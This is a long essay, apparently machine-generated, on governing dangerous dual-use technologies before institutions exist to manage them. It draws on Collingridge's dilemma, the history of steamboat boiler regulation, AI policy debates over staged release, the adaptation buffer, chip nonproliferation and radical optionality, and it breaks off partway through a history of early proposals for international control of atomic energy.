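# Governing Dangerous Dual-Use Technologies Before Institutions Exist to Manage Them

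## Why dangerous technologies arrive before the institutions to manage them

A governance gap is the period in which a technology can already do great harm but no institution can yet contain that harm. In a 2018 chapter for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, Winickoff and Pfotenhauer define technology governance as the exercise of political, economic and administrative authority over the development, diffusion and operation of technology. Their definition covers standards, customs and the conduct of firms as well as law, so an inspectorate, a treaty or an industry standard may close a gap.

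Many technologies that arrive before the institutions to manage them are dual-use, meaning that their beneficial and harmful uses rely on the same knowledge, materials or tools. Nuclear explosives are an extreme case. Sandberg recalls in *Differential Technology Development* that, although their use as weapons was obvious, they were also useful in principle for huge civil engineering works, which was the idea behind the American Project Plowshare. This overlap makes rules hard to write, because a rule strict enough to stop the harmful use usually also prevents some of the beneficial use, and the people who would lose the benefit have good reason to oppose it.

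Regulators are late with almost everything, and societies usually survive the delay. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started to clean them up. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, counts that history as a success because the controls did catch up, but he says this works only if the damage in the meantime includes no sudden collapse and nothing irreversible. In a governance gap, nobody can rely on that condition, because a single failure may kill so many people, or spread so far, that there is no second chance to apply the lesson. The difference between a governance gap and ordinary delay is a matter of degree, and experts often disagree about which one a technology presents because they have to estimate the size of a disaster that has not happened.

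### Collingridge's dilemma

The usual explanation of the lag comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. Genus and Stirling quote its central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge argues that in a technology's early stages, when people can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, he writes, "control has become costly and slow".

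Collingridge used the car as his example, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers and legislators could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they had no way to foresee air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Now that the harms are known, the car is very hard to change because so much else depends on it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Changing an established technology means changing many others that have grown up around it, and by then firms, workers and customers have an interest in keeping things as they are.

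Most people who had tried to escape the dilemma sought better forecasts, but Collingridge thought this hopeless. Decision theory commonly deals with risk, where the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can attach probabilities to them. Collingridge argued that people decide under ignorance early in a technology's life, when they cannot even list the possible outcomes. He therefore advised them to prefer decisions they can correct later. He called a decision corrigible if people can find out quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, if the mistake does little damage, and if they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply.

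This gave him a way to compare technologies before knowing what would go wrong with them. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure, and he applied these tests to nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the space shuttle. Many small units are easier to change course with than a few very large ones, but he admitted that a society that avoids large plants also gives up their economies of scale.

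Croy objects that deciding how much to spend on correctability requires predictions, which Collingridge had ruled out. A developer cannot spend the whole budget on detecting and correcting errors, and the right amount depends on how frequent and severe the errors will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring it either. Croy proposes a weaker rule, that some of the options under development should always be corrigible. He adds that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that how much can be predicted in each case is an empirical question.

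The objection succeeds against Collingridge's advice as a universal rule. It is less damaging when the worst plausible error is a catastrophe, because decision-makers then need only a rough judgment of whether society could recover, rather than a detailed forecast of harms. But that judgment is still a prediction, and Collingridge's theory offers no method for making it.

Experience since 1980 has also shown that the dilemma is less severe than its starkest wording suggests. Parson points out that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Their emissions, wastes and energy demands follow known chemistry, so regulators can anticipate the damage even when the product is new. Disputes have tended to be slow and bitter when scientists first had to discover how the harm occurred, as with the depletion of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons. He finds similar difficulty when the harm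 depends on how people choose to use a versatile capability. Dual-use technologies usually present the second problem, and sometimes both.

### Why institutions lag

Evidence of harm comes late partly because the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable buyers and sellers, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread thinly across everyone. By the time scientists identify the harm, an industry exists to dispute it, and the debate mixes honest uncertainty with paid advocacy. Rare disasters are even harder to learn about, because when a system's severe failures come decades apart, most people who work with it will never see one.

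The people who understand a new technology best are generally the people building it. Collingridge complained that experts worked largely on commission for large organisations and governments, and that this made their advice too optimistic. A related weakness is relying on very few experts. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings established an erroneous threshold for safe exposure. Secrecy rules can also shield key facts from outside criticism, and then an agency without its own specialists cannot check what the developers tell it.

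Even where government has expertise, it may be split among agencies. *Coordinating Technology Governance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that one agency and a limited set of companies could largely deal with asbestos, medical devices or chlorofluorocarbons, whereas newer fields cut across industries. The Federal Aviation Administration handles civil drones as an aviation matter, for instance, but the privacy of the people below may be no agency's responsibility. Voluntary codes can fill such gaps faster than legislation, and nanotechnology attracted more than a dozen significant ones. But such codes are generally unenforceable, and nobody had the job of reconciling the nanotechnology codes with one another or with the law.

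The problem is worse between states, because no authority stands above them. According to Rabitz's *Technology and International Institutions* (2023), a government that helps to create an international body takes on years of negotiation, political risk, awkward changes to its own laws, and often administrative costs with no end date. Governments also know that such bodies can develop in directions they did not intend. A state that restrains its own developers is at a disadvantage immediately and cannot be sure that its rivals will restrain theirs, a difficulty that helped to defeat international control of atomic energy after 1945. Collingridge adds that competition leads firms and states to concentrate on outdoing each other at the same thing and stop looking at alternatives.

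### Steamboat boilers, 1807 to 1852

The early American steamboat shows how a society can learn to manage a dangerous technology through the usual sequence of accident, inquiry and law. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. On 9 June 1816, near Marietta, Ohio, one end of a cylinder blew off the *Washington*, and the scalding water killed several of the crew and injured most of the rest. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts this as the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat. The country had no effective inspection law for another 36 years. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, cite the historian Louis Hunter's estimate that some 3,270 people died between 1816 and 1848.

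People proposed sensible remedies almost at once. In 1817 a panel appointed by the Philadelphia city council recommended testing boilers and fitting each with two safety valves, one locked against tampering. The council sent the proposals to the state legislature, which ignored them. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but state laws could govern only travel within each state, and the boats crossed state lines. According to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a student paper in Harvard's repository, the obstacles in Congress were the owners' opposition, disagreement over what made boilers explode and, most seriously, doubt whether the federal government had the power to interfere with private property.

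The dispute over what caused steamboat explosions was the one that funding for experiments could settle. In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed about 60 people, and the House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. He hired two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them. He then learned that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was already studying explosions but could not afford experiments. The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache listed the tests needed and estimated their cost at about $1,500, which Ingham agreed to pay. Historians generally treat this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

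Bache's team built a small glass boiler, to compare the true water level with the gauge reading, and a larger iron one. They also deliberately burst boilers in an abandoned quarry. The results contradicted several beliefs held by rivermen and engineers. A slow rise in pressure could be just as deadly as a sudden jump. Water did not break down inside the boiler into hydrogen that then ignited. Adding water to a boiler full of overheated steam lowered the pressure, although a reputable engineer had expected the water to flash into an explosive burst. The Institute's reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crew, and penalties, but Congress did not act on the recommendations.

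On 25 April 1838, the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the dead at 151. Invention & Technology gives more than 300 aboard and 117 survivors, which implies a higher toll. The House then passed the bill it had been resisting. The Act of 1838 required inspections twice a year but set no criteria for them, and the inspector's only income was the five-dollar fee the boat's owner paid him. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Even careful inspections did little good, because looking at a boiler does not show whether it will hold, and the Act did not require inspectors to test it with water under pressure. Injured passengers seldom sued, since many owners had no money to pay them. The Institute's findings had also reached few people on the rivers, because its separate report ran to only 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents reprinted long extracts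 in 10,000 copies.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again. The new law created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure, which was capped at 110 pounds per square inch. They could also order changes at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Western owners had wanted the system changed, partly so that the government would pay for the inspections.

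Langlois and colleagues measured the effect on western rivers in explosions per person-mile (one passenger or crew member travelling one mile). The rate fell from about 7.9 per billion person-miles in 1852 to 2.2 in 1853, and was also 2.2 in 1860. Based on the earlier trend, they would have expected 9.5 in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. They detected no effect from the 1838 Act.

Their data also show that the rate in 1852 was already about a tenth of the rate in 1825. They credit much of that decline to small improvements by mechanics and boatbuilders. One was the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing to the boilers while a boat was docked. Older pumps ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, and most explosions happened at or near docks. The estimates come from a first draft and cover only eight years of the new regime, and they allow that something else may have changed around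 1852. Still, the comparison is useful because the two Acts were only fourteen years apart and covered the same technology and the same kind of owners, yet the one with a real test and paid inspectors had an effect that its predecessor did not.

Several things made it possible to learn from these accidents. There were about 230 explosions in three decades, by Invention & Technology's count, and each was over in moments and affected little beyond the boat and the nearby shore. Investigators could reproduce the failure cheaply in a quarry. The boats were also short-lived, with the average age of the western fleet staying between three and four years, so better boilers could replace bad ones quickly. In Collingridge's terms the technology was highly corrigible, but the learning still took 36 years, and thousands of people died in that time.

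### Technologies that would not allow it

This kind of learning can still be possible when a technology could cause a very large disaster. Nuclear power stations and airliners can fail terribly, but Parson counts both among the well-managed risks. Engineers can build in several layers of protection, and competent organisations run the equipment. Operators also record and study the many small failures short of catastrophe, and learn from them what steamboat builders learned from fatal accidents.

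In the harder cases, there are no small failures to study. Before new particle accelerators opened at Brookhaven and CERN, a few physicists asked whether collisions of heavy nuclei might set off a process that destroyed the Earth. Others considered the idea absurd. Experts assessed the risk, and the experiments went ahead without disaster. Parson observes that this could have been sound risk management or a lucky gamble, and that the good outcome does not show which it was.

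Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took the argument furthest in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Its best-known thought experiment starts from the lucky fact that nuclear weapons need rare materials, which must be refined in expensive plants that are hard to use for anything else. Before physicists understood fission, as Sandberg points out, they had no reason to be sure that a chain reaction could not be started with household ingredients. If it could, and the method became widely known, a few of the millions of people able to build a bomb would want to use one. The police could not find them all beforehand, and each explosion would make the method better known. Investigating afterwards would not help much, because the cause would already be clear and the ingredients would still be easy to get.

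Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features of the present world. States have a limited capacity to stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. There is no effective global governance to solve the most serious coordination problems between states. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people would act destructively even at great cost to themselves.

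Sandberg's survey of past bans gives limited support for banning dangerous technologies. Bans tend to work where the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail where small groups can develop it cheaply and out of sight. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, for example, struggled because computer code is so portable. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. This pattern reverses part of Collingridge's advice. He distrusted large, capital-heavy plants as inflexible, but a government can find and shut them. The small, cheap, dispersed technologies that make it easier for a society to change its mind are the worst kind to have when the danger lies in what a stranger may do with them.

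Bostrom considered two general remedies for such technologies. One is preventive policing effective enough to catch almost any individual before he acts, which in the extreme would mean constant surveillance of everyone. The other is global governance strong enough to bind every state. The main objection is that these powers are themselves a catastrophic risk. A government that could watch every citizen and had no foreign rival might make tyranny permanent, and the danger it was meant to prevent may never arise. Bostrom acknowledged this risk and did not claim to have proved the hypothesis.

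The case for acting early holds if the first serious accident or misuse of some technologies would do more harm than a society can accept as a way of learning to manage them, and if there is some warning before those technologies spread. These conditions can be met even if the hypothesis is not true in its strongest form. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls this warning period the "adaptation buffer", the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available.

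## Proposals for acting before institutions exist

Long before the current debate about AI, researchers studying other technologies proposed involving the public early, letting a technology spread in stages, and sharing what people learn about its hazards. All of this can begin before an agency or treaty exists, but each proposal relies on assumptions that fail for some technologies.

### Early public involvement

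*See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, did much to shape the case in Britain for involving the public early. It followed years of public anger over mad cow disease and genetically modified (GM) crops, and officials feared that nanotechnology, which engineers matter at the scale of molecules, would be next. British scientists had at first blamed distrust on ignorance and tried to educate people. Later they held consultations, but mostly about the risks of technologies already close to use. Wilsdon and Willis wanted to move the discussion "upstream", to when researchers and funders are still deciding what to develop.

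Their reasoning begins with what worries people. Officials usually ask how likely a technology is to cause some known harm. Researchers at Lancaster University compared attitudes to GM crops and to information technology, and found that the public also wants to know what unexpected effects might follow, who would deal with them, and whether those people deserve trust. Others ask who owns the technology and who benefits. Developers and their funders settle many of these matters early, often before regulators have a product to review. Critics of Britain's 2003 national debate on GM crops complained that it came too late to change the direction of research or the commitments the main players had made. Outsiders can influence such choices only if someone consults them earlier.

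Someone also has to use the results of public consultation. In 1994 the Science Museum and a British research council brought a panel of ordinary citizens to a London college for three days to question experts on plant biotechnology, before an audience of more than 300. The panel reached conclusions, but nobody had arranged for them to influence policy or research. The Dutch government, by contrast, did use the results of "constructive technology assessment", a set of methods for addressing social concerns while a technology is being designed.

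The main evidence that early discussion helps is a comparison within biology. Public debate about human embryo research began in the 1980s and kept pace with the science, and many people think it went better than the debate about GM crops. But the two fields differ in other ways, including who stood to benefit, so the comparison cannot show that timing made the difference.

Critics doubt that the public should have this role. *Technological Risks (GMO, Gene Editing), What Is the Problem With Europe?* argues that science is not a matter for democracy, and that the most organised activists are likely to capture any process that treats it as one. *Open Engagement* reports that many scientists also think people without expertise should not help decide scientific matters. One reply is that the questions about ownership and purpose are not scientific, so a molecular biologist has no special authority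 over them. This answers the objection about competence but not the one about capture. A small panel that spends days questioning experts is harder for campaigners to dominate than an open meeting, but the result then depends heavily on who picks the panel.

Timing is also a problem. If organisers wait until the technology is well understood, firms may already have locked in the important decisions, and *Moving engagement upstream* (2007) warns that the exercise may then serve only token purposes. If they start early enough to matter, citizens have very little to go on, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. Soft Machines' *Uncertainties about public engagement* describes the follow-up report by the think tank Demos as much more uncertain in tone than its first.

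Supporters can defend early public involvement as a democratic right, whether or not it improves the technology. But it offers limited protection against a dangerous technology, because it only influences developers who are willing or obliged to listen. A citizens' panel may persuade a research council not to fund something, but it cannot influence a foreign weapons programme or a criminal.

### Staged diffusion

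Staged diffusion means expanding access to a technology, or the scale of its testing, in steps, and using the results of each step to decide whether to take the next. Its supporters assume that developers cannot find every harm before anyone uses the technology, and that limited use will reveal some of the harms they missed while the damage is still small. They also assume that the developer can stop or reverse the expansion, and that whoever decides on the next step is willing to refuse it.

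AI companies can meet these conditions for a while. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) recommends "staged release", in which a company makes a model available gradually. At first the company may let outsiders use the model only through its own servers, where it can filter requests, monitor use and cut off customers who break the rules. The gradual release gives everyone else time to prepare. Project Glasswing took the same approach in 2026, giving selected defenders first use of an AI model that finds software flaws.

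The company loses this control once others have the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Meta at first gave the weights of its Llama model only to researchers who asked for them, but someone leaked them online within about a week. Small teams with access to weights can often remove the safeguards cheaply, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Even a company with perfect security controls only its own releases, and a competitor may release an equivalent model all at once.

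A limited release can also miss the misuse that matters most. Suppose one user in a million would attempt a serious attack. A trial with a thousand users would almost certainly not include one, so its good record would be very weak evidence about a release to a hundred million. Developers can partly make up for this by paying experts to try to misuse the system during the trial. For rare, deliberate harms, this testing and the extra time are more valuable than the record of ordinary use.

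Restricting a dual-use technology also limits its benefits. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a model whose knowledge of virology has been removed or blocked. It may be less useful to a terrorist, but also helps students and disease researchers less. A developer who keeps a system at an early stage for years may prevent harm, but nobody will know how many cures were delayed as a result.

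### Shared learning

The Franklin Institute's findings on boilers reached few of the people who needed them, and the case for shared learning is that knowledge is often wasted this way. A hazard that one developer finds probably exists at other firms too, and those who find it often can't fix it. Sharing the knowledge can help others avoid an accident of their own. For AI, Bernardi and colleagues propose that companies report large training runs before a model exists, test results before its release, and data on its use afterwards, and that governments set up systems for reporting incidents.

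Describing an unrepaired weakness also helps attackers. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan respond to this concern with the history of software security. For years, anyone has been able to download automatic tools that find flaws in programs on a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools too, and had the advantage of deeper access to the systems they were testing. Even so, security was poor in the early years of the internet, and at one point 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

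That history is reassuring about software because a company can fix a program and send the fix to millions of users, but nobody can do the same for people susceptible to a new virus. When a fix takes years, publishing the details gives the attacker a long advantage, so it makes more sense to tell only those who can work on the defence.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, suggest dividing the information in a similar way. Companies would publish what is safe, so that academics and independent researchers could check it, and send the sensitive details confidentially to a government agency. The agency would have to understand those details and keep them secret, and they think American state governments generally lack the capacity to do this securely.

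Liability discourages firms from sharing information even when there is no attacker to worry about. A firm that reports a near miss may create evidence for a future lawsuit, and steamboat owners refused to help the Treasury's investigators. Full immunity would remove that fear, but Winter and Bullock consider the threat of lawsuits one of the main reasons AI companies have to avoid causing mass harm. Legislators could protect the report itself while keeping the firm liable for any accident. Employees may still report a danger when their firm will not, and Winter and Bullock want federal protection for those who warn an agency of a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

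Rivalry is harder to deal with. Firms want to keep their trade secrets, and competition law makes them wary of sharing information. Winter and Bullock propose official guidance or "safe harbours" that would expressly allow companies to share certain kinds of safety information. As an example of cooperation between governments, they cite the British AI Security Institute, which tests models before release and shares results with its American counterpart. Britain and the United States are close allies, however, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether the United States and China would do the same.

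### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner argues that people who want to keep dangerous AI out of most hands indefinitely have overlooked how quickly a given level of AI performance becomes cheap. She agrees with them that better models may make it much easier to attack power grids or build biological weapons, that some people will try, and that a single success could be catastrophic.

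Although the best models keep getting more expensive to train, matching the performance of any past model gets cheaper over time. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Toner therefore separates two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems at a given time. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can watch the few companies able to afford those systems. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Only one or two companies may have a system with that ability at first, but more can reproduce it each year, so a government trying to contain it has to watch more and more people.

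Toner illustrates this with a hypothetical in which the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps falling. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually anyone with a large plot of land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Control would become more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but Toner says that AI capabilities that first need a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

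Legislators have come close to making this mistake. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, R1. Winter and Bullock report that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million.

Toner expects dangerous capabilities to spread eventually, so she wants governments and companies to use the adaptation buffer to build defences. They could help power and water operators rework their security, and use the best models to work on defensive software before attackers have anything similar. They could also prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She calls these proposals a sketch and says she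 is not an expert in either field.

### The case for nonproliferation

Toner was replying in particular to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives. They argue that states can restrain one another by threatening to retaliate, but that terrorists are too unpredictable for this, so governments must limit what terrorists can do. Past controls on weapons of mass destruction concentrated on scarce ingredients such as enriched uranium. They think advanced AI chips can be controlled in the same way, because the chips are physical objects that few companies can make.

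Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that named the buyer, and owners would have to report any resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also estimate their location from the time signals take to reach them, and shut down if they had crossed a forbidden border. Hendrycks and colleagues also want strong protection against theft of model weights, and safeguards that stop models from helping with attacks. They expect rival states to cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes did over nuclear materials.

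They argue that chips are the right thing to control, citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This supports controls on frontier models, since a group without many chips will not build the best model of its day. But it does not show that any particular dangerous ability will keep requiring many chips, and a terrorist needs only that ability. Toner therefore thinks export controls can limit who builds the largest clusters, but calls them useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement.

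Kapoor and Narayanan add that nonproliferation depends on a single point of control. If a technical advance suddenly made models much cheaper to train, a society that had relied on keeping them scarce would have no other protection.

Much of this disagreement is about how long restriction should last. Toner favours keeping frontier models private for months or years, and she reports that many people who call for nonproliferation want something similar when pressed. The remaining dispute depends on whether a defence is possible. A temporary delay is enough if hospitals and power companies can protect themselves within a few years. But if some capability had no workable defence, a delay would only postpone the disaster, and permanent restriction would be worth attempting even if it was intrusive and probably incomplete. Neither side has shown whether a workable defence against AI-assisted biological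 weapons is possible.

### How long the buffer lasts

The length of the buffer is the date when a capability becomes widely available minus the date when people clearly foresaw it. It helps to split this into two parts:

buffer = warning before any model has the capability + lag before everyone can get it

The buffer is long enough if it is at least as long as the time that defence needs.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier in May 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. In July the British AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. One yardstick for the time defence needs is Illinois SB 315, a state AI law with roughly 18 months between its signature and the first required audits.

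| Warning before the first model has it | Lag before open-weight models have it | Buffer | Compared with 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 months | 14 months short |
| None | 7 months | 7 months | 11 months short |
| 12 months | 4 months | 16 months | 2 months short |
| 12 months | 10 months | 22 months | 4 months to spare |

If nobody prepares until a company announces the capability, time runs out long before the audits begin. A forecast a year earlier covers most of the shortfall of time, and holding back open releases for six more months covers the rest.

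The warning depends on forecasting and testing. Toner praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. OpenAI had already written that its Deep Research system was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, so Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had begun and that work on defences should start. Earlier forecasts give more time but are more likely to be wrong, and officials who spend heavily on a danger that never appears will find it harder to raise money for the next one.

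Delay is less dependable than the table suggests, because the least cautious developer with the capability decides when the lag ends. If one company waits six months and a competitor releases an equivalent model in the meantime, the public gains nothing from the wait. The lag may also be shorter than the figures for open-weight models suggest, because attackers do not need to wait for an open copy if a company sells access to its new model immediately and they can get around the safeguards.

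The 18 months are only a rough guide to how long defence takes. They leave out the time it took to write and pass the law, and the time needed to repair any problems an audit finds. Some defences, such as software updates, are much faster, while a hospital may need years to replace old equipment.

Very fast AI progress would shorten the buffer. If development became twice as fast, a forecast that now gives 12 months of warning might give six, and a four-month lag might shrink to two. The buffer would then fall from 16 months to eight, while legislatures and hospitals would move no faster. Toner admits that her strategy may fail if progress is that fast, especially if several new threats arrive together with economic and political turmoil. Even with a single threat, a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

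### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide what to do with the time. They trace harm through a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most proposals about advanced AI try to change which capabilities exist or who can get them. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean everything that reduces the damage, taking the capability and its spread as given.

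One of the paper's examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal sensitive files. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff names and contact details private, and governments can make it riskier by punishing offenders. The paper calls this avoidance. Defence means making an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few of them open the most sensitive files. Remedy means limiting the damage after a theft, for instance by having planted false documents among the real ones beforehand. For an attack on a power grid, the remedies include backup generators for hospitals and practice in restarting the grid.

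These measures work whether the attacker used a leaked model, a stolen one or no AI at all. They also don't restrict beneficial uses, so a society that adapts well can accept wider access to the technology.

Bernardi and colleagues propose choosing among them through a cycle that society repeats as AI changes. People identify and assess the risks, look for possible responses and judge their cost and side effects, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. The results inform the next assessment. The paper defines resilience as a society's capacity to carry out this cycle. A faster cycle shortens the time needed for defence, so a given buffer is more likely to be enough.

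They do not claim that their particular suggestions would succeed, and the changes in their historical examples came slowly. Britain eventually reduced smoking and pedestrian deaths, but societies took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. A better precedent is the American government's decision to fund work on hardening infrastructure because it expected the spread of AI tools that find software flaws.

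### Radical optionality

Someone has to carry out these measures, and governments may lack the staff and the information to do so. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to build that capacity now and hold back from restrictive rules until they know more. Their strategy, which they call "radical optionality", follows from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did.
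- Its abilities, its risks and the best way to handle them are deeply uncertain.
- A dual-use technology of such importance will need some government oversight.
- The institutions to provide that oversight will take years to build.

The plan gives no argument for its first assumption, and a reader who rejects that assumption has little reason to accept the rest. The fourth assumption is the least controversial, given how long it took to regulate steamboats.

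Their measures include confidential reporting by AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security at AI laboratories and much more effective hiring. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and they consider even that far too little. They also want definitions that an agency can update, so that rules don't go out of date as SB 1047 would have. The word "radical" refers to the spending. If the stakes are as high as they suppose, a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is still worth paying for. But this reasoning would justify almost any expense, and it doesn't help an official with a limited budget choose between measures.

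Free-market advocates object that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit the risk and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They add that an ignorant government may panic and regulate more harshly than an informed one would. Others argue that flexible rules are undemocratic because they let officials decide matters that belong to legislatures. The reply is that rules need some balance, and that an unprepared government is more likely to resort to emergency measures, which are even less democratic.

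They find it harder to answer the fear that a government will use its new capacity against its opponents. They cite the dispute between the American Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, in which the government seemed to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in contract talks. They therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They argue that testing models and protecting whistleblowers give a government little extra power over its citizens.

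Private regulation is another alternative, but its leading advocates also want a competent public office to license the private regulators. Bullock (2026) concedes that the strategy may not go far enough for people who want strict rules immediately, but argues that it would still improve on the current situation.

One reader of Bullock's article doubted that an agency could keep an expert staff if its leaders served at the president's pleasure. Another pointed out that someone must eventually decide when to use the powers the government has built up. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect automatically when a specified event occurs, so legislators would make that decision in advance. But they would have to choose the right event while still deeply uncertain about the technology.

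### When is an intervention extraordinary?

Governments may be tempted to go beyond capacity-building when a danger seems close. To judge how exceptional such a step would be, Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether it restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, particularly when a less restrictive remedy exists. They also ask whether it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse, and whether the government is bypassing normal lawmaking, for example by declaring an emergency. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

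They consider voluntary testing before release a mild intervention and controls on chip exports a modest one. Serious nonproliferation would be a much stronger intervention. They estimate that public capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier, so they think a government determined to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones. It might end up deciding which research people could publish. They fear that each new technology would then bring demands for further restrictions. They cite the American restrictions on encryption software, which the government later withdrew and which would have hindered the security that online banking now depends on.

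The test helps compare measures, but it does not establish how large a danger would justify an extraordinary one. Any restriction during a governance gap will tend to count as precautionary, because it is imposed before the harm occurs. The other two questions therefore distinguish better between proposals. If a legislature debated and passed a licensing law for advanced chips, the law would burden people who had done nothing wrong, but it would not bypass democratic control, whereas an executive order might.

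Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which restricts nobody. They say governments neglect it because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, all of which the American federal government handles poorly. An order to a handful of AI companies is much easier to issue. They would rather repair the normal process than rely on such orders, but they do not estimate how long that would take, and by their own figures governments have a few months to act on each new capability.

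## Atomic energy, 1944 to 1970

While the United States was still building the first atomic bombs, a few of the scientists and officials who knew about them proposed an international body to control the technology. They wanted to create it while only one country had the bomb. They failed, and governments built today's institutions slowly, after several more countries had tested weapons.

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is a rare form of uranium that engineers must separate from the common form in very large plants. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons. Reactors can also generate electricity and make radioactive materials for medicine, so a complete ban would have prevented benefits that many people in the 1940s expected to be enormous. Reformers therefore called for "international control", meaning binding agreements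 or a powerful organisation that would prevent weapons while allowing peaceful uses. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces these proposals from 1944 to 1951, mostly from the American side because historians know much less about Soviet decisions.

### Bohr's approach to Churchill and Roosevelt

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from his occupied country in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British scientists working on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. He soon began to worry about what would happen after the war. According to Aaserud's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Bohr wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally against Germany, about the bomb before using it. He thought that if Soviet leaders first learned of it from an explosion, they would lose all confidence in their allies,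 making it impossible to negotiate controls with them.

Bohr thought any lead gained through secrecy would be short, because physicists everywhere knew the underlying science. He published parts of his wartime memoranda in an open letter to the United Nations, *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950). In July 1944 he had warned Roosevelt that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh a temporary advantage. By March 1945 he expected simpler production methods to let any country with large industrial resources build the bomb. He proposed universal access to scientific findings, international oversight of every major industrial and military plant, and a standing committee of experts to adjust the controls as the science changed. The 1944 memorandum had contained almost none of this detail, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that it left out inspection, existing weapons and the order in which countries would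 act.

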